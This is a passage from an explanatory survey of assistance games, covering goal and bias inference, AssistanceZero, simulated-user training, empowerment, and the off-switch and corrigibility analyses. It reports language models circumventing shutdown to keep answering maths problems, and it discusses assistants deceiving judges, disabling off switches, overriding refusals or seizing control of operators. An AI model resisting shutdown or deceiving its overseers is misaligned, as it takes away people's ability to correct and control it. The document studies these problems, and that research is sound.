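- **Short-sighted planning.** A person who looks only a few steps ahead may never notice the option she would like best.

An assistant that correctly models a human's bias can correct for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built models that infer preferences together with false beliefs and inconsistency over time, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. For example, if someone walks to a café that closed last week, such a model can infer that she likes the café and does not know it has closed. People who were shown the same choices explained them in a similar way.

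An assistant that assumes the wrong bias can infer an absurd goal. Suppose it explains the student's late nights by assuming that she overvalues immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues point out that it might then infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. An assistant that attributes too many mistakes to a person also has more reason to overrule her, including when she wants to switch it off.

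Even a well-documented bias can come from the researcher's model. Psychologists have found that people seem to learn more from good news than from bad, and more from results that confirm their choices. They usually find this by fitting a model in which each new result has the same weight, however much the person already knows. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted this kind of model to a simulated learner that followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the same two biases appeared even though the learner had neither. The learner gave less weight to each new result as its evidence grew, which the fitted model could not represent.

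Since people differ, recent methods estimate a person's biases while helping her. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decisions to the human. The assistant models her as first thinking of an action herself, then switching to the advice with a probability that depends on how much better the advice looks to her. If she rejects the advice, she may want something else, or she may have failed to see why it would help. The assistant therefore keeps a joint belief about her goal and her biases, and updates it with each response. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, this assistant did better than one that ignored biases, and better than systems that first learned her goal and then took over the decisions.

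Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who reason well but forget. Someone who searches for her phone in odd places may be acting sensibly on a faulty memory. The method considers many possible rates of forgetting and simulates what a person with each rate would now remember. It then gives more weight to the rates that best predict the person's next move. In a simulated maze, where the user had to remember an object to choose the correct exit, the method identified her rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use that estimate to decide whether a reminder was enough or it should tell her which way to go. The method requires the designer to know the general form that forgetting takes and the user's goal.

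### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

An assistant that starts without assumptions cannot learn both a person's goals and her biases by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. If someone drinks coffee every morning, for example, at least three explanations fit.

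| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| coffee | she takes what she likes most |
| tea | she takes what she likes least |
| nothing in particular | she takes coffee whatever she wants |

In general, any reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. More data cannot help, because all these pairs make the same predictions. This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL, much of which disappears if the assistant can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Asking the person what she likes does not help either, because her answers are also behaviour that such a planner can produce.

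Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. "She wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that minimum, while a realistic explanation has to add a great deal, such as how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second row of the table, also takes very little extra code, so a realistic explanation is hardly simpler than its exact opposite. They prove the claims about the trivial and reversed explanations for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are complex, and support this with evidence from psychology.

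They also give a less contrived example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. Either goal explains her decision, even though the two are exact opposites. Someone who could see how Alice made the decision could tell whether she had considered the odds or Bob's manner, but would first have to know which processes in her brain represent each.

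In an assistance game, the designer's model of the human serves as the planner, so solving the game does not avoid the problem. The designer can use data to detect a model that predicts badly, but not to choose between two models that predict equally well and imply different goals.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They suggest looking for the smallest set of these assumptions that would let an assistant learn the rest from data.

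Shah and colleagues tried two sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone who consistently does the opposite of what she wants also satisfies it. One set therefore adds that she is close to optimal, and the other adds that the assistant knows her goals in some of the tasks. (Zhu and colleagues can infer forgetting because their method is also given the user's goal.) Shah and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases, and looked for the rewards that would make the network behave as those people did.

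Learning the planner in this way could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this error outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, assistants would need both to learn from data and to use what researchers already know about human biases. They also expected their method to improve as networks become better at planning, though it would still need the extra assumptions.

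## Training an assistant on a large problem

For games too large for value iteration, researchers train neural networks on simulated play. An early attempt, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), trained both players together. Two networks move around a 5-by-5 grid with ten pieces of fruit. One network stands in for the human and knows whether to collect lemons or plums. The other, the assistant, does not, and the two cannot send messages. The pair gains 1 point for each correct piece and loses 1 for each wrong piece.

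In some versions of the game, the networks developed ways of communicating that nobody had programmed. When moving cost the stand-in points, it moved very little, and the assistant learned from these few movements what to collect. In another version, the assistant sometimes knew the goal, but the stand-in could not tell whether it did. The assistant learned to ask by moving to where the stand-in could see it, and the stand-in answered by stepping towards the object if they should collect it.

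Ten people then took the stand-in's place in the fruit game. They scored 4.2 points on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the two networks scored 4.6 together. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant went after the wrong fruit. In the other games, people did as well as the stand-in. Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to habits that the networks had developed with each other. In one version, for example, each trained pair usually opened with the same move, but that move differed between training runs.

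Laidlaw and colleagues avoid private codes of this kind by first choosing a model of the human and then training only the assistant, on a far larger game.

### The Minecraft building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move, and place or break blocks within reach. Across all locations and block types, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are available at any moment. Only the human sees the plan of the house, θ.

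The reward depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the planned one. An action that reduces this distance by one earns 1, and an action that increases it by one loses 1, whichever player takes it.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the plan has a plank in a certain empty spot, and a 60% chance that it doesn't. Placing a plank there is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the assistant should wait. If the human then lays planks on both sides and the probability rises to 90%, placing the plank is worth 0.8. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to dig out the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

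### Why the standard method learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

The reward was too noisy to learn from because it included the results of the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant stopped doing either. It therefore never got good enough at guessing the plan for building to gain more points than it lost.

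To reduce the noise, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best version built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that training on this changed reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Under the shared reward, a correct block earns 1 point whoever places it. If the assistant earns that point only by placing the block itself, it may have a reason to stop the human from building.

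### Predicting the goal and planning with the prediction

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. A tree search imagines many possible continuations of the game and compares them. To do this, it needs to know what will happen after each action and how much reward it will bring. In chess, the rules supply this information. In an assistance game, both the human's response and the reward depend on θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. Its network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

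- **Action:** how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is.
- **Value:** how much reward is still to come.
- **Goal:** the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- **Human's next action:** the probability of everything the human might do next.

The goal output is a compressed form of the assistant's belief about θ. It gives 10 probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in all, whereas a complete belief would need one for each of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action, because whether a plank is correct depends only on what the plan has in that spot.

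To choose an action, the assistant runs a series of simulations. Each one starts from the present situation and goes through these steps:

1. It picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is the average total reward that earlier simulations found after a, and π(a) is the network's probability for a. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, n(a) is how many of them tried a, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search to promising actions that it has rarely tried.
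2. It draws a human action at random from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward, using the goal probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is new to the search. The network estimates the value of this situation, and the search updates the averages for all the actions that led there.

The assistant then favours the actions that the simulations tried most often. The imagined human action is added to the network's input history, so the predicted goal also changes during the simulation. The search can therefore find that waiting to see what the human does next is worthwhile.

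Training alternates between playing and learning. After each batch of play, the software adjusts the action output towards the search's choices and the value output towards the rewards that followed. It adjusts the other two outputs towards the true plan and the simulated human's actions. The network therefore has a precise target for every location in the house, whereas PPO had only the noisy total reward. The network also needs a memory of earlier steps, because without one the assistant did not help at all.

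With a simulated human based on imitation, and houses that the assistant had not seen in training, the results were as follows.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Two further tests help explain the difference. AssistanceZero did as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation while it is helping someone. The researchers also trained PPO to predict the goal, but this did not improve on its best version. Predicting the goal seems to help mainly when the assistant can use the prediction to plan.

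### Choosing the simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two by reinforcement learning to maximize reward when building houses. Three others learned to imitate people from recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. One imitation model learned from the sessions without an assistant, one from the sessions with an assistant, and one from all 18. The last three models each combine one of these imitation models with planning.

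The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the other models that learned from all the sessions. The prediction error is high when a model gave a low probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
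| imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build much faster than people and predict their actions poorly. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small mistakes lead to more. A misplaced block creates a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the model predicts less accurately.

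Planning corrects this. The combined model runs a tree search that starts from the imitation model's probabilities and looks for actions that also bring the house closer to the plan. The constant c sets the balance between imitation and progress toward the plan. The model built faster than people when c was 10 and more slowly when it was 50, so the researchers chose 30.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall, so the researchers used one for the rest of their experiments.

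### Comparison with other training methods and a test with people

The next comparison was with the first two stages of training a language model. For pretraining, a network learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's actions without seeing the plan. The resulting assistant works like autocomplete, acting when it is confident about what the human will do next. For supervised fine-tuning, the network then learned to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant.

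These two assistants built only 2% and 3% of the house, while the one trained with AssistanceZero built 26%. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the first two assistants, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant. However, the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but more recordings might have helped more.

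Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Because every participant tried every condition, differences in skill could not distort the comparison. The order of the conditions was balanced across participants, since people get faster at building a house they have built before. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had.

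Participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

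The study shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people, at least with a task whose goal is easy to write down. It does not test the argument that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive, because it has no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF compares single responses, which makes little sense here because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

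The human model was also fixed during training, so the assistant learned a best response to it, but the simulated human never learned to use the assistant better. All the results come from one game, in which the software can check every block against the plan.

### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how developers could train a chatbot in this way. Messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state. Each θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model reads the description and plays the user, and the assistant sees only what this user writes. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

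In this setting, a clarifying question can lead to a higher reward several messages later. The assistant gets no reward for deceiving the simulated user if the judge detects that the task is unfinished. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

Each part can fail. A written description may leave out things that a real user cares about, and the judge will not notice the omission. The simulated user may be clearer and more patient than real people are. The judge may have biases that the assistant learns to exploit, and an assistant that can fool the judge again has an incentive to deceive.

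Training with simulated users can work. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards each response according to how well simulated conversations go after it. In a study with 201 people, this training increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. Their set-up is close to the recipe. They extracted users' intentions from real conversations and showed them to the simulated user and the judges, but not to the assistant. They then trained copies of the same small language model with different simulated users, including a language model instructed to play a user and a model fine-tuned on what real users had written.

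In one study, 283 people compared two assistants side by side while working on a piece of writing. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58% of the time.

The training scores did not reveal this. The first assistant had improved from 69 to 89 points out of 100 with its own simulated user. It scored only 73 with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with that user scored 83. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned one did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user. As in Minecraft, data from real people helped.

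*CollabLLM* improved satisfaction, even though Suh and colleagues count it among the methods that use role-playing users. The two projects calculated rewards differently, so a role-playing user may be good enough for some training methods. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that overly cooperative simulated users can make assistants look better than they are.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated users fine-tuned on real conversations sound natural but are extremely poor at sticking to their assigned task. In an assistance game, this would give the assistant a misleading training signal, because the judge would score it on one goal while the user's messages pointed to another. The paper uses reinforcement learning to keep the simulated user on task.

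Other researchers deliberately make the user less informative. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) degrades the simulated user's messages after they are written but leaves the task unchanged. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training an assistant to find the missing parts of a specification in a limited number of exchanges.

The reward can also come from the simulated user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user writes private thoughts about each response and rates it, and these ratings help train the assistant. The ratings may capture annoyance that a judge would miss, but they also give the assistant a reason to fool the user, as in RLHF.

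### Deciding when to ask

Most of these methods train the assistant by trial and error, without AssistanceZero's explicit belief and search. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for solving assistance games cannot handle goals and messages in ordinary language. The network can list ten block types for every location in Minecraft, but it is impossible to list everything a user might mean in ordinary language.

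REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask the user a question or act immediately, needs no training. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it could ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each possibility, updates the scores and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting immediately.

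The method also takes into account that users can correct the assistant afterwards. In the coding task, where the assistant is 60% sure of the original order, asking earns 9 and guessing earns 8.4 if a repair costs 4. If a repair costs only 2, guessing earns

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2,

so the assistant should write the code and let the programmer correct it.

On a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions when they had more time to think. REVOIR looks only a step or two ahead, so it cannot plan a long series of questions. Its estimates are also only as good as the language model that simulates the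 user.

### Helping without inferring a goal

In a rival approach, the assistant keeps no belief about θ and instead tries to increase the human's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions affect what happens next. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure this by the mutual information between her current action and a later state, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Suppose she is in a corridor with two doors and tries each equally often. If both are locked, she stays in the corridor whatever she does, and the mutual information is 0 bits. The assistant can help by unlocking both, without knowing which room she wants. Her choice then determines which room she ends up in, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

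They prove a link to reward. If the human is noisily rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain reward, but only on average over all possible goals. The proof also assumes that every pattern of rewards over the states is equally likely. This is far from true of people. In Minecraft, for example, hardly any of the possible arrangements of blocks is a house that someone would want.

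Myers and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, pairing the assistant with a simulated human that imitated real players rather than with real people. In three kitchens, the pair scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points. With an assistant that inferred a reward, the scores were 60, 6.0 and 39. That assistant was a weak baseline, since the scores with one that acted at random were 59, 6.0 and 69.

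In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to code completion. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, they take existing programs and use a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and all four together have a probability of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would learn to stop after the third piece.

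In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from the assistant. The assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may explain much of the preference. All the tasks were competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained in an assistance game.

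Such an assistant avoids acting on a wrong guess about the goal, but it also doesn't give help that requires guessing the goal correctly. In the coding task, it might write the loop that finds the duplicates and leave the order of the list to the programmer. Even if she always wants sorted lists, the assistant sorts them for her only when the code she has already written makes that choice predictable.

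Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer holiday options, but an assistant should not try to prevent it. The designer must also decide whose empowerment counts, since giving one person more influence can leave others with less. Ellis and colleagues add that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power in general, though their own method targets the human's empowerment.

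An assistant can both infer the human's goal and empower her. Lazarski and Fisac describe their pragmatic assistant as maximally empowering, because the human can use it to achieve any goal in the game. That could include a goal that leaves her with fewer options afterwards.

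## Checking that the assistant will accept being switched off

Russell points out that a machine with a fixed task has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot finish the task once someone has turned it off. Some language models have behaved this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown and went on answering 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Thorstad cautions that only unfinished maths was at stake, and adds that other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply.

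An assistant in an assistance game aims only to increase the human's reward, so if she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that it is about to do something she does not want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model to find out when this evidence is enough to keep the assistant from disabling the switch.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the coding assistant finds a folder of old test data that slows down the programmer's project. The programmer knows whether she still needs the data, but the assistant does not. Deleting the folder is worth U to her, and the assistant believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. It moves first and has three options:

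- **Act.** It deletes the folder without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch first. This earns U.
- **Switch itself off.** This earns 0.
- **Wait.** It tells her what it plans to do and leaves the switch working. She then either lets it go ahead, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

Acting earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the programmer always chooses correctly, waiting earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

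Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistant's incentive to wait, Δ (delta), as the expected reward from waiting minus the expected reward from the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the assistant go ahead when the action is worth U, and E is the average under the assistant's belief. In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. If Δ were negative, the assistant would do better to act at once or switch itself off.

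### Why waiting pays with a rational human

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more, and otherwise presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative. Waiting earns U if U is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Acting always earns U and switching off always earns 0, so waiting earns at least as much as either for every value of U, and therefore also on average.

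They also prove that Δ is positive if the assistant thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, however small the chance of either. Waiting is better than acting because the human would stop a bad action, and better than switching off because the human would allow a good one. In the example, waiting beats acting by 0.2 × 20 = 4 and beats switching off by 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 4.

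The proof holds however confident the assistant is, but the incentive to wait shrinks as its confidence grows. If the assistant is 99% sure that the programmer wants the folder deleted, acting earns 9.7 and waiting earns 9.9, so Δ is only 0.2. If it is completely sure, Δ is 0 and it has no reason to prefer waiting.

The human's choice also has to depend on U. Suppose she lets the assistant go ahead with some fixed probability q, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then earns 4q, which is never more than the 4 from acting. An assistant in this game would do well to protect its switch from lightning, which strikes good and bad plans alike, but not from a person who knows what she wants. (The theorem assumes that she can also see everything relevant about the plan, an assumption that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes.)

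### Waiting as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected reward of someone who makes the best use of it. The assistant learns from the human's response whether U is positive or negative. If it could look this up before deciding, its expected reward would rise from 4 to 8, as it does when it waits.

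Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that deferring to someone is not quite the same as learning from her. An assistant that defers has to do what she says, whereas one that only learns could hear a refusal and go ahead anyway. This makes no difference if she is always right. Suppose instead that the programmer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting then earns

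0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only while e is below one third.

The same threshold determines whether the assistant would find a refusal convincing. When the programmer refuses, she has either blocked a good deletion by mistake, which has probability 0.8e, or correctly blocked a bad one, which has probability 0.2(1 − e). Ignoring all her refusals would therefore add

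0.8e × 10 − 0.2(1 − e) × 20 = 12e − 4

to the expected reward, which is a gain only if e is above one third. In other words, the assistant waits only if it would obey a refusal of its own accord. When e is 0.4, waiting earns 3.2. An assistant that could listen and then decide for itself would earn 4, because it would delete the folder whatever she said.

A more confident assistant tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the programmer wants the folder deleted, it waits only while e is below about 2%. In a similar example from Neth, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once earns 40 on average, and asking her first earns 40.5 if her answer is reliable. The assistant stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. People mishear, lie and deceive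 themselves often enough that an error rate this high is realistic.

Good's theorem assumes the assistant is certain that it will update its belief by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected reward. Neth notes that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real assistant can at best approximate it. He also notes that an assistant designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes prefer not to receive information.

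Asking usually has a drawback, too. If it takes up time worth c, waiting earns 8 − 12e − c, so with a perfectly reliable programmer the assistant should ask only if c is below 4. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that an assistant certain of her wishes gains nothing from asking, so any loss from asking is enough to stop it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket its operator cannot see. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and going ahead would be worth −840 to an operator who cares about the damage. If she understands that a question means danger, the robot should ask whenever the chance that she cares is above 100/840, or about 12%.

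In the off-switch game, the human's response is the assistant's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could change the result. For instance, if the coding assistant could learn from the project's records whether anyone still uses the folder, it might disable its switch, read the records and then decide for itself.

### Humans who make mistakes

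The error rate e is the same for trivial and disastrous actions, but people are more likely to notice a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyse a noisily rational human, who lets the assistant go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

This is the two-option case of the usual formula, with switching off worth 0. (In their paper β is the other way up, so a higher value there means a less rational human.) They assume that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and show that

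Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The terms have the following meanings:

- **σ²** measures how uncertain the assistant is about the value of the action.
- **E[π′(U)]** is the average slope of π. It measures how much more likely the human is to let an action go ahead when the action is slightly better.
- **|μ|** is the size of the assistant's best estimate of U, ignoring its sign. It shows how strongly the assistant favours acting over switching off, or the reverse.
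- **Pr(C)** is the probability of a correction, meaning that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. If μ is positive, she does this by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she does it by letting the action go ahead.

The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions,

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)].

The left-hand side is the expected reward from waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which earns μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. The calculation for a negative μ is similar.

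The second term of the formula for Δ is what the assistant would lose from corrections if they were unrelated to the value of the action, as lightning is. The first term is what the assistant gains because corrections do depend on that value. The table shows both terms for a belief with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, as in the folder example.

| Human | Allows an action worth 10 | Blocks an action worth −20 | First term | Second term | Δ |
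|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfectly rational | 100% | 100% | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| β = 0.05 | 62% | 73% | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| β = 0 (random) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

An assistant with this belief would still wait for the human in the second row, who makes quite a few mistakes, but not for the human in the third row.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think an assistant should always wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ² is small. The toddler would press a big red button for reasons unrelated to how well the car drives, so the average slope of π is close to zero. Δ is then negative, and they say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the button.

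### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

A normal distribution fits many beliefs badly, including the one in the folder example, which has only two possible values. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of human error. Because the human has only two options, every error consists of choosing the worse one. They conclude that the assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's probability of choosing correctly in each of these two cases. In the folder example, waiting earns

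0.8 × r₊ × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − r₋) × 20,

where r₊ is the probability that the programmer allows a good deletion and r₋ is the probability that she blocks a bad one.

Under the formula, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose two programmers are each wrong 20% of the time. One blocks every bad deletion and also a quarter of the good ones, so the assistant earns 6 by waiting for her decision. The other approves everything without looking, so the assistant earns 4, the same as if it hadn't waited.

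Five numbers are enough only if the human is equally reliable for all good actions and equally reliable for all bad ones. Using them for a noisily rational human underestimates the value of waiting.

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by treating a person who makes a mistake as a rational player who wants the opposite of what she really wants, so the assistant sometimes faces a partner and sometimes an opponent. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive and return to modelling mistakes as random. The choice does not affect the assistant's expected reward, which depends only on how likely each of the human's responses is.

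Benavoli and colleagues also let the assistant form its belief from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, the assistant first saw 30 noisy choices by a human with randomly generated tastes. It then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. Versions of the assistant that kept a probability distribution over her tastes deferred in some of the simulations. A version that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, because it assigned no probability to that estimate being wrong. Benavoli and colleagues compare this version to an ordinary neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty.

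### What extra uncertainty costs

A designer might make an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it waits more often. Suppose the designer lowers the coding assistant's probability that the programmer wants the folder deleted from 80% to 67%. The assistant now expects to earn about 0 from acting, so it waits as long as the programmer's error rate is below one half instead of one third. But the true probability is still 80%. If she is wrong 45% of the time, the assistant waits and earns 8 − 12 × 0.45 = 2.6 on average, although acting would have earned 4. The designer might accept this loss because the 80% could itself be a mistake.

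Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the trade-off in a simulation. A designer programs an assistant for a population of customers whose preferences vary, and the assistant receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants. The designer can make the assistant more uncertain by telling it that the signal is noisier than it is. The expected reward was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened the assistant's incentive to wait but lowered the expected reward.

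The loss was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because it has to decide what to propose before anyone can approve it. Suppose the programmer wants exactly one of several folders deleted, and the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. An assistant that follows the evidence earns 8 on average. One that ignores the evidence and picks a folder at random earns 5 if there are two folders and 1 if there are ten. The programmer never makes mistakes, so she blocks every wrong proposal and the assistant does no damage, but it is hardly any use.

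*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related conflict between obedience and reward. When people are not perfectly rational, an assistant that models their preferences well can earn more reward by acting on those preferences than by following every instruction. A designer who wants an assistant that always obeys must therefore accept less reward or find a reason for obedience that does not depend on expected reward.

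### Making the machine indifferent

An older idea is to remove the AI's interest in its off switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to do either.

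Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version of this proposal. If nobody presses the switch, the machine receives the reward for its normal task. If somebody does, it receives a reward for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected task reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody presses.

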